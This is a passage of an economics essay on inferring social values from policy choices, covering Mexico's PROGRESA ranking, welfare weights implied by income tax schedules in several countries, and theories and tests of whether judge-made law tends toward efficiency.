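These estimates don't show what officials had in mind. Officials first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a score that predicted this classification from other characteristics. Village meetings reviewed the resulting lists and changed a few cases. Nobody had to estimate how much a household would gain. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) describes a similar situation in services for homeless people, where the rule is to help the most vulnerable household first but evaluators judge success by how many households stay housed. Björkegren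 and colleagues' method would produce welfare weights for a programme that ranked households only by vulnerability, even if its staff had never compared households' gains.

Officials who did think about gains could not have known the results of a later experiment. *The impact of conditional cash transfer programs on indigenous households* reports concerns that cultural and geographic barriers might cause indigenous families to benefit less from such programmes. An official who shared this worry and still ranked these families first would have been favouring them. Björkegren and colleagues accept that the implied values can differ from officials' own if officials held different beliefs about the effects, and suggest that officials could use the results to correct the policy.

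### A survey as an outside check

Researchers who infer values from an institution's choices can rarely compare them with the values people state. Björkegren and colleagues tried this in 2023 by surveying 429 residents of Mexico. Respondents chose between sums of money for households that differed in one trait. For example, a respondent might choose between 100 pesos for an indigenous household and increasing sums for a similar non-indigenous household. The sum at which she switches shows how much weight she gives one household relative to the other, and for the median respondent it would be about 107 pesos.

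The researchers also applied their method to a revised score that the government used when it expanded the programme in 2003. The table shows the effect of each trait on the welfare weight, on the same logarithmic scale as before:

| Trait | 1999 ranking | 2003 ranking | Residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
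| Each additional member | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each additional year of the head's age | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' preferences as similar to the values implied by the original ranking, but the match is loose. The signs agree for income, household size and schooling, but only the residents' weight on schooling is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it is less than a tenth as large as the programme's. The signs differ for age and indigenous status. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the result for indigenous households a mismatch that the government could correct.

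The 2003 ranking is closer to the residents' answers on all five traits, partly because its weights are all nearer to zero. The check may therefore distinguish rankings that fit public opinion better from those that fit it worse. But the same programme implied two different sets of values within a few years, and anyone who wanted to train an AI system on its values would have to choose between them.

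The residents supported paternalism, which the ranking also seemed to reflect, but for different outcomes. They wanted the government to give children's health more weight than they expected parents to give it. Relative to consumption, they valued a day of school at about three times the value implied by the 1999 ranking. Only such ratios are meaningful, because the researchers rescaled the residents' values for outcomes so that their average size matched that of the programme's values.

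VoxDev also reports that a programme designed around the residents' values would have produced average outcomes "quite close" to those of the actual one, with average consumption only about 1.4 per cent higher. But even a programme designed only to improve consumption and one designed only to improve health would differ by just 2.5 per cent, so similar averages are weak evidence of similar values. The residents' values would also have raised the effect of indigenous status on priority from 0.606 to 2.289.

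Stated preferences have problems too. Björkegren and colleagues ran an earlier survey of 315 computer users in 2021. They excluded people who failed a comprehension test, answered too quickly or admitted to answering at random. The remaining respondents gave indigenous households slightly less weight than others, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that they gave them more. The answers can also depend on who responds. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), a British survey, found an inequality-aversion score of 0.44 among people with household incomes below £20,000 and 0.54 among those with £60,000 or more. The Mexicans who answered in 2023 were also judging a policy from the 1990s, and public opinion may have changed since then.

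Some economists would trust the survey more than the ranking. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) argues that economists are unlikely to learn much about people's views on distribution from their actual choices. A researcher can put any choice in a survey, but an observer of real decisions is limited to those that happened to arise. On this view, there is little reason to train a system on the ranking where it disagrees with the survey. The case for the ranking is that it determined who received real money, while the survey respondents' choices were hypothetical.

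The survey was not a fully independent check either, because it had helped decide which traits the model could consider. In the 2022 draft, weights could depend on the five traits that respondents to the first survey had chosen most often from a list of seven. The two traits left out were gender and agricultural work, and the 2025 paper kept the same five. A programme that favoured farm workers might therefore appear to favour people with little schooling. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy, whose bias can look like a preference about income if the analyst leaves race out of the model. The model also assumes that the programme placed no value on any outcome the analyst leaves out.

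## Welfare weights recovered from income taxes

Björkegren and colleagues needed an experiment to find out how much each PROGRESA household would gain from cash. The gain from tax relief is easy to state, because a dollar of relief is worth a dollar to whoever gets it. The cost to the government is uncertain. People change how much they earn when tax rates change, so a dollar of relief can cost more or less than a dollar. An economist who can estimate that cost at each income level can work out which welfare weights would leave the government with no reason to change its tax schedule.

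### From a tax rate to a welfare weight

A higher tax rate on top earners raises money for everyone else, but it gives those earners a reason to work less or hide more of their income. In the theory of optimal taxation, which the economist James Mirrlees set out in 1971, the researcher starts with a set of welfare weights and finds the tax rates that best balance these effects. Diamond and Saez, in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, call the theory normative because it derives tax rates from a social objective, given limited resources and people's responses to taxes. The inverse-optimum method works backwards from actual tax rates to the weights.

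The recovered weights depend on the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage by which taxable income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar. A woman who pays 42.5 per cent tax on her last dollar keeps 57.5 cents of it. If a tax cut let her keep 58.1 cents, about 1 per cent more, and the elasticity were 0.25, she would report about 0.25 per cent more income.

Suppose that a top rate of 42.5 per cent applies to income above $400,000, and that people above this line earn $1.2 million on average. The government considers raising the rate by one percentage point. If nobody changed their behaviour, the average top earner would pay $8,000 more, which is 1 per cent of her $800,000 above the line. But she would keep 56.5 cents of each extra dollar, 1.74 per cent less than before. At an elasticity of 0.25, her income falls by about 0.43 per cent, or $5,200. The government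 loses the 42.5 per cent it would have collected on that income, about $2,200, so its net gain from her is about $5,800.

The top earner is worse off by the full $8,000. Earning less adds almost nothing to that loss, because she gains time or is spared effort. If the government does not raise the rate by a point, it must value $8,000 in her hands at least as much as $5,800 spread over the population. If it also does not cut the rate by a point, it cannot value the $8,000 any more than that. Her welfare weight is therefore 5,800 ÷ 8,000, or about 0.72.

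In general, the weight on top earners is

*g* = 1 − *a* × *e* × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *t* is the top tax rate and *e* is the elasticity. The number *a* measures how thick the top tail of the income distribution is. It equals the average income above the line divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the line, here $1.2 million ÷ $800,000 = 1.5. A lower *a* means a thicker tail, with more income far above the line, so a higher rate collects more money for the same loss of earnings. Similar formulas give the weights further down the income scale, where *a* depends on how quickly the number of earners changes from one income to the next.

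Diamond and Saez made this calculation for an American top rate of 42.5 per cent. They found that the rate was optimal with a weight of 0.72 if the elasticity was 0.25, and with a weight near zero only if the elasticity was as high as 0.9. The table extends the example to other elasticities:

| Elasticity | Net revenue from the $8,000 | Implied weight on top earners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7,100 | 0.89 |
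| 0.25 | $5,800 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | about zero | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | −$2,600 | −0.33 |

Economists usually assume that the welfare weight on the highest earners is close to zero, because an extra dollar adds little to the well-being of someone who is already rich. Diamond and Saez calculated that, on one common assumption, an extra dollar was worth 3.9 per cent as much to someone with the average income of the top 1 per cent ($1,364,000 in 2007) as to a family with the median income ($52,700).

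A negative weight is much stranger. At an elasticity of 1.2, cutting the rate would bring in more revenue and leave top earners better off, and the government could share out the extra revenue so that everybody gained. A government that understood this and still kept the rate would be treating a gain to the rich as bad in itself. Its objective would violate the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody. An AI system that adopted a weight of −0.33 would be willing to spend up to 33 cents of public money to make a rich person one dollar poorer.

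The weights therefore depend heavily on how people respond to taxes, which economists have not settled. In *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009) reviewed the evidence from tax returns and set out the assumptions under which this elasticity is enough to work out the best tax rate. Their 2012 published version put the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. In the example above, that range gives weights from 0.87 down to 0.56.

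The inferred weight also depends on why top earners report less income when taxes rise. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, distinguish between top earners who work less, those who avoid tax, and those who bargain less hard over their pay. In their model, only the lost work is a real limit on top tax rates, because governments can reduce avoidance by enforcing the rules, and a pay rise won by bargaining comes at someone else's expense. If much of the measured response is bargaining, the formula overstates the harm from high taxes, and the weight needed to justify a rate of 42.5 per cent is higher than 0.72.

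### Negative weights in France and Sweden

Whether the French weights look reasonable depends on what counts as a tax. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008) calculated the share of an extra franc of earnings that single workers lost in 1995 through income tax and reduced benefits. The share rose from 18 per cent for the lowest-paid to 36 per cent for the highest-paid. Health insurance contributions added roughly 15 percentage points. They thought these contributions should probably count as a tax, because people paid in proportion to their earnings but received much the same cover.

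When Bourguignon and Spadaro left out health contributions, the weights were positive and fell with income at elasticities of both 0.1 and 0.5. Including them produced negative weights for roughly the richest 5 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. By trial and error, they found that the weights stayed positive as long as the elasticity was below about 0.35, or about 0.75 without health contributions. Studies of French workers had found elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2 for men and about 0.5 for married women, so the evidence did not show whether the elasticity for France was above or below 0.35.

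The negative weights also depend on the shape of the top tail of incomes, where a household survey contains few people. At an elasticity of 0.5, Thomas Piketty's earlier estimate of the thickness of the French tail would allow a tax rate of up to 58.8 per cent before the weight turned negative. The highest rate in the sample was 57 per cent, so the weight would be positive. France's national statistics institute then estimated a thinner tail from tax records, which lowers the limit to about 50 per cent and makes the weight negative again.

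Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three explanations. The French authorities may have believed that people hardly respond to taxes, they may have had an objective that violates the Pareto principle, or they may not have been maximising anything. The economists consider the first explanation the least likely and find the others somewhat reassuring, since real tax systems may owe more to political forces than to any well-defined social objective. But the calculation produces a full set of weights even if nobody was maximising anything, and a reader cannot detect the problem from the weights alone.

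In *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, Bastani and Lundberg (2017) studied childless single people of working age from 1971 to 2012. The top tax rate, including value-added tax and employers' contributions, reached 91 per cent in 1982. At an elasticity of 0.2, the rate that would have raised the most revenue was between 55 and 65 per cent, and the actual rate was always higher. The weight on top earners was therefore negative in every year. It ranged from −6 to −0.2 and settled just above −1 from the early 1990s. The elasticity would have had to be between 0.03 and 0.16, depending on the year, for the top weight to be zero.

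Swedish officials left unusually good evidence of what they believed about these responses. The committee that prepared the 1991 tax reform concluded that the elasticity of labour supply was 0.25 to 0.3. Given that estimate, the tax rates of the 1980s make sense only if the government put a strongly negative weight on the rich. But the committee's work led to lower rates, so it is at least as plausible that the old rates were a mistake. Bastani and Lundberg suggest that politicians may have come to understand the trade-off better, may have hesitated to cut taxes when the benefits would take years to appear, or may have wanted a narrow spread of incomes enough to give up revenue for it.

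In the latter half of the period, a small difference in elasticity changes the sign of the top weight, which is positive at 0.1 and negative at 0.2. In 2009 the Swedish finance ministry assumed that women's working hours respond slightly more than men's, with an elasticity of 0.1 or 0.15 against 0.05 or 0.1. Taxable income can respond more than working hours do, because people can also change how they report their income, so the ministry's figures are not enough to determine which elasticity to use.

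The Swedish weights are also unusual at lower incomes. They are highest for people outside work, at 1.6 to 3.3, but among workers they peak near the middle of the income scale instead of at the bottom. Bastani and Lundberg cannot tell whether Swedish governments wanted to help the middle class or were seeking the median voter's support. The pattern may also come from leaving out public services. Sweden provides childcare, health care and education to everyone, and the model assumes that people at all incomes benefit from them equally.

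Dutch economists have also found that the welfare weights on top earners are negative unless people respond very little to taxes. This holds for both the actual tax system and the political parties' proposals.

### American taxes from 1979 to 2010

In the United States, the weights on the rich look too high. Lockwood and Weinzierl combined official income figures for eight groups, from the poorest fifth to the richest 1 per cent, with the federal tax rates for a couple with two children. At an elasticity of 0.3, the weight on the richest 1 per cent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. The weights were nearly identical across the bottom four-fifths of the population, although on conventional assumptions a household with $60,000 should have a third of the weight of one with $20,000. For more than two decades, high earners paid much lower rates than the usual theory recommends, as did middle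 earners to a lesser extent.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate on earned income from 50 to 28 per cent. In the top-bracket formula, with *a* at 1.5 and the elasticity at 0.3, this cut raises the weight on top earners from 0.55 to 0.83. Lockwood and Weinzierl's estimates, which also allow for changes in the top tail, show a marked rise between 1980 and 1990.

Americans may not have come to value the rich more during those years. The reform also closed many deductions and exemptions, so the old rate of 50 per cent probably overstated what high earners lost on an extra dollar. Lockwood and Weinzierl think society's judgments may have been stable all along, and that the old tax code reflected them poorly. If so, the weights for 1980 are wrong, but if the old code was accurate, the values behind it changed considerably within a decade.

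The problem is worse in earlier decades. Saez reports a top statutory rate of 91 per cent from 1950 to the early 1960s and 70 per cent after the Kennedy tax cuts. With the same *a* and elasticity as before, 91 per cent implies a weight of about −3.5. Lockwood and Weinzierl traced the top weight back to the early twentieth century, using more limited data, and found enormous variation.

To see how much these differences matter, they used the weights to estimate the cost of unequal growth. Disposable income in the United States grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2010, but much of the growth went to high earners. They multiplied each group's gain by its welfare weight and added up the results. They then looked for the slower growth rate that, if every group had shared it, would have been equally good by this measure. The table shows the share of growth that society would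 have given up to keep inequality at its 1979 level:

| Weights inferred from | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 taxes | 3.8% | 12.5% | 29.2% |
| 1990 taxes | 1.2% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| 2000 taxes | 1.6% | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| 2010 taxes | 1.4% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the cost is 4.3 per cent of growth under the 2010 weights, an average of $1,580 per person. Under the 1980 weights it is almost three times as much, an average of $4,560 per person. Lockwood and Weinzierl consider the lower figure remarkably small, given how much Americans argue about inequality.

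The weights also affect the measured harm of recessions. Between 2007 and 2010, average disposable income fell by 12.3 per cent, and high earners took most of the loss. Under the 2010 weights, this was as bad as an equal loss of 9.4 per cent for everyone, but under the 1980 weights the figure was only 4.6 per cent. An AI system that used the older weights to advise on economic policy would treat unequal growth as a far bigger problem, and a recession that mainly hit the rich as a far smaller one.

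### Three assumptions that cannot all be true

Lockwood and Weinzierl describe the puzzle of the American weights as a trilemma. Each of these statements is plausible, but at most two of them can be true:

- The weights inferred from tax policy reflect society's values.
- Society believes that people respond to taxes about as much as economists usually estimate, with an elasticity of no more than 0.4.
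- Society's true weights follow the conventional pattern and are close to zero for the highest earners.

The second statement is about beliefs because a government that overestimates the harm done by taxes will keep them low even if it cares little about the rich. Together, the first two statements imply a large weight on the richest 1 per cent, which contradicts the third. For that weight to be nearly zero, society would have to believe that the elasticity is at least 1.0, and possibly more than 1.4.

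Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence of such beliefs, but they found no survey that asked the public directly. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the effects of legislation, used a range of 0.1 to 0.3 in 1978, 0.2 to 0.4 in 1996 and 0.1 to 0.3 again in 2012. Some economists reported much higher figures around the time of the 1986 reform, including Lawrence Lindsey, whose estimates for high earners in 1987 were above 1.5. Later research attributed such results largely to people shifting income between years to take advantage of tax changes, and the estimates came down. High estimates might help explain why Congress cut the top rate in 1986, but not why the implied weight on the rich was still so high in 2010. Lockwood and Weinzierl leave open the possibility that the public perceives long-run responses that researchers cannot measure.

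Another explanation is that Americans do put a high weight on the rich. They could do so even if they think a dollar does more for a cleaner than for a millionaire, because weights can also express judgments about fairness, as Saez and Stantcheva (2013) argue in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*. A society may give more weight to people who already pay a lot of tax, or less to people who would work if they couldn't claim benefits. It may also favour people from disadvantaged backgrounds because they had to work harder for the same income. In that case, weights fall with income because fewer high earners come from such backgrounds, and they fall more slowly in a country where many poor children grow up to be rich.

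Fairness could therefore explain the American weights, but it would also limit where else they apply. If a weight of 0.6 rests on the belief that high earners deserve their pay, it can't be used to decide how to divide flood relief or hospital beds. The weights may not even apply to a very different tax system. Saez and Stantcheva's approach can evaluate only small changes to an existing system, partly because the weights may depend on how much tax people already pay.

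The remaining response is to deny that tax policy reflects society's values. In a 2014 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of Americans said upper-income people paid too little tax, and 13 per cent said they paid too much. In another survey, only about 35 per cent of respondents since 1977 had agreed that officials care about the average person's problems or that average citizens have much influence on politics. Political scientists have found that American policy responds more to the opinions of the rich than to those of middle-income people.

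Lockwood and Weinzierl then tested how firm the Gallup result was. They put its question to about 200 people online and first showed some of them official figures on how much income each fifth of the population earned, how much federal income tax it paid, or both. They reweighted the answers to match the political views of Gallup's respondents:

| Information shown first | Too little | Fair share | Too much |
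|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Shares of income | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Shares of tax | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Shares of income and tax | 48% | 28% | 24% |

The share who thought that upper-income households paid too little fell from 71 to 34 per cent among people who saw who pays the tax. Each group had only 39 to 54 members, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop is too large to put down to chance. The mismatch between tax policy and public opinion may therefore be smaller than the Gallup poll suggests, although in all four groups more people said "too little" than "too much". The question also didn't cover how much more the rich should pay, so the answers cannot be turned into a welfare weight to compare with the one inferred from taxes.

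Lockwood and Weinzierl call the evidence inconclusive. They defend the method by arguing that Americans constantly debate the income tax, especially the top rate, so it is less likely than more obscure policies to serve narrow interests. If tax policy doesn't reflect what the public wants, they see little hope of inferring the public's values from other policies. They add that if a congressional committee or a self-interested group of voters had controlled the outcome, the weights would still be informative, but about that committee's or group's values.

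### The same weights as costs

The trilemma arises only for someone who treats the weights as values. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, interprets them as costs. In the earlier example, cutting the top rate by a point would give the top earner $8,000 and cost the government $5,800, or 72 cents per dollar. The weight of 0.72 is therefore also the cost to the government of giving a top earner one more dollar through the tax system, whether it chose the tax rate carefully or at random.

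Hendren wanted these prices to measure economic efficiency. Around 1940 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A situation is efficient if no change passes this test. Economists usually apply the test by adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars, which gives everybody the same weight. But compensation has to go through taxes and benefits, which change people's behaviour. Hendren therefore multiplies each person's gain or loss by the cost to the government of giving that person a dollar.

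He estimated from all American income tax returns for 2012 that this cost was about $1.15 for people with the lowest incomes and $0.65 for those with the highest. Giving a dollar to low earners costs the government more than a dollar because it tops up low wages through a tax credit, and people adjust their earnings to receive more of it. Giving a dollar to the rich costs less than a dollar because lower tax rates lead them to earn more, and the government taxes the extra income. By making taxes less progressive, the government could give the rich about $1.77 for every $1 it took from the poor.

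Suppose a trade agreement gives low earners $1 for every $1.50 it costs high earners. It fails if the dollars are simply added up, but it passes with Hendren's weights, under which the gain counts as $1.15 and the loss as about $0.98. If high earners lost $2 instead, the loss would count as $1.30 and the agreement would fail, because the government could help the poor more cheaply through the tax system. Someone who doesn't care about equality can accept both results. Hendren points out that a policy that passes may still be undesirable if the government never compensates the people who lose from it.

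Hendren also used the weights to estimate the cost of unequal growth in the United States, and put it at 15 to 20 per cent of growth since 1979, against Lockwood and Weinzierl's 4.3 per cent. Most of the gap arises because Hendren compares actual growth with growth that gives everyone the same number of dollars, while Lockwood and Weinzierl compare it with growth that raises all incomes by the same percentage. When Lockwood and Weinzierl repeated Hendren's calculation with their own weights for 2010, they got 15 per cent. Choosing between equal dollars and equal percentages is a moral judgment that can't be inferred from the tax schedule.

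The difference between costs and values matters most when people's behaviour changes but the law does not. Suppose that better enforcement makes it harder to hide income, and the elasticity for top earners falls from 0.3 to 0.15. With a top rate of 42.5 per cent and *a* at 1.5, the weight on them rises from 0.67 to 0.83. The new figure is correct as a cost, since a dollar of tax relief for top earners now costs the government 83 cents instead of 67. But an AI system trained to treat the weights as values would start to give top earners more priority because enforcement had improved.

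## Efficiency as the supposed objective of judge-made law

Hendren used tax data to measure economic efficiency and left open whether anyone in government wanted it. The legal scholar Richard Posner, later a federal appeals judge, made a bolder claim in 1973. He argued that the rules of the common law, which judges make through decisions that bind later courts, are by and large efficient in Kaldor and Hicks's sense. Posner and the economist William Landes later defended this view for tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving. They argued that its rules are best explained as if judges were trying to promote efficiency.

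The words "as if" matter because judges have rarely used the language of economics in their opinions. Landes and Posner's claim is about the pattern of the rules, whatever reasons the judges gave. If it is right, a researcher inferring values from judgments has little left to estimate. She doesn't need to solve for welfare weights, because a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it.

Posner made this claim about common law, not all law. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) describes his view as being that common law mostly increases total wealth, while statutes mostly redistribute it, often to special interests.

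### The Hand formula

The standard example comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Learned Hand, the appeals judge, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). The owner is negligent, and has to pay, if he left out a precaution for which

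*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose an attendant costs $50 a day, his absence raises the chance of a sinking that day by 2 in 1,000, and the barge and its cargo are worth $40,000. The expected loss from leaving the barge unattended is 0.002 × $40,000 = $80. Since $50 is less than $80, the owner was negligent. If an attendant cost $100 a day, hiring one to avoid an expected loss of $80 would waste $20, so the owner would not be negligent and whoever owned the cargo would bear its loss.

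The same comparison applies to each additional precaution. If a second attendant would lower the risk by a further 1 in 1,000, he would save $40 a day and cost $50, so the owner doesn't need to hire him. Someone who looked only at the total would miss this, because two attendants together cost $100 and save $120.

A researcher can also use the formula in reverse, as economists did with the EPA's decisions. A court that finds an owner negligent for omitting the $50 attendant implicitly values the loss at $50 ÷ 0.002 = $25,000 or more. If it excuses another owner for whom the attendant would have cost $100, it implicitly values the same loss at $50,000 or less. If Posner's theory is right, this range should include the market value of $40,000. But courts seldom put numbers on *B* and *P*, so scholars have mostly had to argue from the general form of a rule.

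### Judges who prefer efficient outcomes

In Posner's own explanation, legislators listen to lobbyists and may consider who will gain from a bill, but judges must not favour a litigant for being deserving. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998) summarises the rest of the argument. Judges are so well shielded from personal interests and political pressure that they can pursue only efficiency or redistribution, and they have poor tools for redistribution. For example, a judge who makes landlords pay for more repairs may help the tenant in court, but landlords can then raise the rent for all their other tenants.

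According to Rubin, economists found this unconvincing because it ultimately relies on judges having a taste for efficiency. Attempts to identify what judges want have not helped much. Richard Higgins and Rubin expected judges to avoid having their decisions reversed because reversals would harm their chances of promotion, but they found only a weak relation between reversals and promotion. Another researcher found that federal judges were more likely to be promoted if they took positions that the Justice Department favoured, such as imposing harsher antitrust penalties. This is evidence that judges are ambitious, but it doesn't give them a reason to write efficient rules.

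If Posner is right about judges' motives, efficiency is at least a value that judges hold, though the public may not share it.

Other scholars traced efficient rules to custom. Harvard's *Economic Perspectives on Legal History* cites the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's argument that close-knit groups such as whalers and ranchers develop rules that maximise the group's wealth, and that courts can then adopt these rules. In *Adjudication as a Private Good*, Landes and Posner (1979) describe the Yurok Indians, who had precise rules about property and injuries but no state to enact them. Landes and Posner suggest that such rules come from competition, because a society with no limits on killing would tend to disappear. On this account, a rule may have survived because it helped a group last, even if the group's members gave other reasons for it.

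### Inefficient rules that end up in court

In 1977 Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest each proposed an explanation in which judges' motives hardly matter. Most disputes settle, and courts can change a rule only when a case reaches them. If disputes over inefficient rules reach court more often than disputes over efficient ones, judges will replace inefficient rules more often, even if they aren't trying to make the law more efficient.

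Suppose sparks from a railway's engines will burn $100,000 worth of crops over the coming years. Spark guards would prevent the fires and cost the railway $40,000. An efficient rule would make the railway liable, because the railway would then buy the guards. But under the current rule it is not liable, and the farms' insurer bears the losses. After a fire, the insurer considers a lawsuit to overturn the rule. Each side would spend $10,000 on the case and would have an even chance of winning. They can settle over this fire, but a bargain about all future fires would involve too many other people.

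The lawsuit is worth half of $100,000 minus its costs, or $40,000, to the insurer, which will not settle for less. The railway expects to lose half of $40,000 plus its costs, or $30,000, and will not pay more, so the case goes to court.

Now suppose the rule already makes the railway liable, and the railway wants to overturn it. Its lawsuit is worth half of $40,000 minus its costs, or $10,000. The insurer would pay up to $60,000 to avoid the case, so they settle and the efficient rule stays in place.

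The process works even if judges decide by tossing a coin. Suppose there are 100 rules, half of them efficient. Each year, litigants challenge 20 per cent of the inefficient rules and 5 per cent of the efficient ones, and courts overturn half of the challenged rules. In the first year, five inefficient rules become efficient and on average 1.25 efficient rules become inefficient. The process levels off when 80 of the 100 rules are efficient, with two rules a year changing in each direction. Some inefficient rules therefore remain at any time, as Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser also found in a more elaborate model.

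Rubin's version works only if both sides have a lasting interest in the rule. If 100 farmers who each expect to lose $1,000 take the insurer's place, none of them will spend $10,000 in court. The railway has $40,000 at stake, so it will challenge a liability rule until it wins, and no farmer will find it worthwhile to reopen the question. The inefficient rule then becomes permanent. If neither side expects a similar dispute again, neither has a reason to litigate over the rule, so it stays as it is. Priest's version doesn't depend on lasting interests in the same way. He argued that inefficient rules raise the amounts at stake, which makes lawsuits more likely.

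Landes and Posner objected that a lawsuit can also strengthen the precedent it was meant to overturn. A litigant who knows this has less reason to sue, which weakens the pressure towards efficiency. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, pointed out that judges see only the disputes that arise under existing rules, so even judges who want efficiency may be unable to tell which rule would be better.

Rubin himself came to doubt that common law is more efficient than statute. In 1982 he argued that scholars had mistaken a difference in efficiency between periods for a difference between judges and legislatures. In the nineteenth century, American statutes made land easier to sell, gave married women the right to trade it and turned government land into private property. In the twentieth century, judges struck down contract terms that consumers had good reasons to accept, a practice he considered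 as inefficient as rent control. He attributed the change to interest groups, which had become cheaper to organise and could use the courts as well as the legislature.

In *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, Zywicki looks to judges instead for the cause. English courts once competed with one another, a single precedent bound later judges only loosely, and people could often avoid a rule by writing a contract, so litigants had little to gain from winning a favourable rule. Zywicki says he assumes, rather than tests, that efficiency has recently declined.

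If litigation explains why rules are efficient, the law can become efficient without anyone valuing efficiency. In the example, the insurer and the railway each want to save money, and the judge tosses a coin. A researcher who applied McFadden's method to the resulting judgments could infer a consistent concern for total wealth that none of the three had.

### A law more precise than its judges

In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) assume that judges are biased, some towards victims and others towards the people victims sue. Judges also dislike the extra work of changing a precedent, so only those who strongly disagree with it do so. They usually distinguish the precedent rather than overrule it. Distinguishing means keeping the old rule but adding a new fact on which the outcome also depends.

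The economists' example is a dog that bites someone while off its leash. The relevant facts are how aggressive the dog is (*a*) and how crowded the place is (*d*), each of which varies evenly from 0 to 1. By the Hand formula, the owner should have used a leash, and is therefore liable, if *a* + *d* is at least 1. In the first case to reach an appeals court, only the dog's temperament comes up, so the judge sets a threshold on *a* alone. If mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, the best threshold is one half. Applying it gives the wrong result in 25 per cent of all possible cases. For example, the owner of a fairly gentle dog on a playground is not liable, while the owner of a fierce one in an empty forest is.

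A later judge can distinguish this precedent by adding the second fact. With the best thresholds, owners of gentle dogs are liable only if *d* is at least 0.75, and owners of fierce dogs if it is at least 0.25, which lowers the error rate to 12.5 per cent.

Even a biased judge can improve the rule. If she favours victims and sets the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.1, the error rate falls to 17 per cent, although nearly all of the remaining mistakes harm owners. But a judge can also use the new fact to make the rule worse. If the first judge made every owner liable, the second could limit liability to the most crowded places, which would in effect abolish it.

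Gennaioli and Shleifer proved that the law improves on average when judges make a rule depend on additional facts, even if the judges are extremely biased. Their biases tend to cancel out, while the additional facts remain in the rule. They named this result the Cardozo Theorem after the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another. They also found that the law becomes fully efficient only under implausibly strict conditions.

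The theorem depends on the judges agreeing that a mistake is a departure from the Hand formula. Every judge in the model dislikes both kinds of mistake, and they disagree only about which is worse. A judge who thought that owners should always pay, because the victim did nothing wrong, would define mistakes differently. With enough such judges, decisions might still become more precise over time, but about something other than efficiency.

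### A test with 461 decisions

For decades, scholars argued about these mechanisms with little evidence of how rules change. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) tested the theory, which two of them had helped to build, in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*. They followed one rule through all 461 American state appeals decisions they could find in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005.

The economic loss rule bars people from suing in tort over a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and rain gets in, the homeowner can't sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, though she may be able to sue for breach of contract. If the water also ruins her furniture, she can sue in tort. The case for the rule's efficiency is that builders and their customers can decide in a contract who bears such risks, and they know their business better than a judge does. In all but 11 of the disputes,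 the two sides had a contract or could have made one.

Before they could look for a move towards efficiency, the researchers had to define the efficient rule. They considered three possibilities:

| View | What would be efficient | Evidence against a move towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The rule with no exceptions | Courts keep making exceptions |
| Middle | The rule with the exceptions most courts accept, such as fraud | Courts keep making exceptions that most other courts reject |
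| Broad | Whatever suits the detailed facts of each case | None that these data could provide |

Courts applied the rule without an exception in 63 per cent of cases, made a widely accepted exception in 25 per cent and made an unusual one in 12 per cent. One unusual exception let homeowners sue because they had no contract claim.

Courts made exceptions of every kind less and less often until the early 1990s, but then the trend reversed. Unusual exceptions had fallen to about 10 per cent of cases by the mid-1990s, then rose again over the last decade of the data. Niblett and colleagues write that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged on the middle view.

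The statistical evidence for the reversal is not overwhelming, since the rise in unusual exceptions is significant only at the 10 per cent level. It is significant at the 5 per cent level when the researchers include cases in which a court accepted such an exception in principle but found that it did not apply to the facts.

Changes in lawyers' tactics explain part of the reversal. As courts rejected more claims of negligence, more plaintiffs alleged fraud, which most courts accept as an exception. The change in tactics doesn't explain the unusual exceptions, which were mostly old ones that courts elsewhere had already refused.

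The states also went in different directions. Courts in Colorado consistently let homeowners sue builders in tort, while those in neighbouring Utah did not. Among the five states with the most cases, New York made exceptions in 16 per cent of them and California in 53 per cent. California's rate was falling and Florida's was rising. Construction is much the same in each state, so it is hard to see why different rules would be efficient. Niblett and colleagues checked whether region, economic growth, the way states choose judges or the judges' politics could explain the differences, and none did.

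Experience seems to matter, since courts made unusual exceptions more often in a state's first ten cases than in later ones. Sympathy may matter too. Courts made such exceptions in about 18 per cent of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as an individual homeowner, sued a strong defendant, against 7 per cent where both sides were strong. But sympathy cannot explain why the rate was also about 18 per cent when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, though there were only 34 such cases.

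### What the test leaves open

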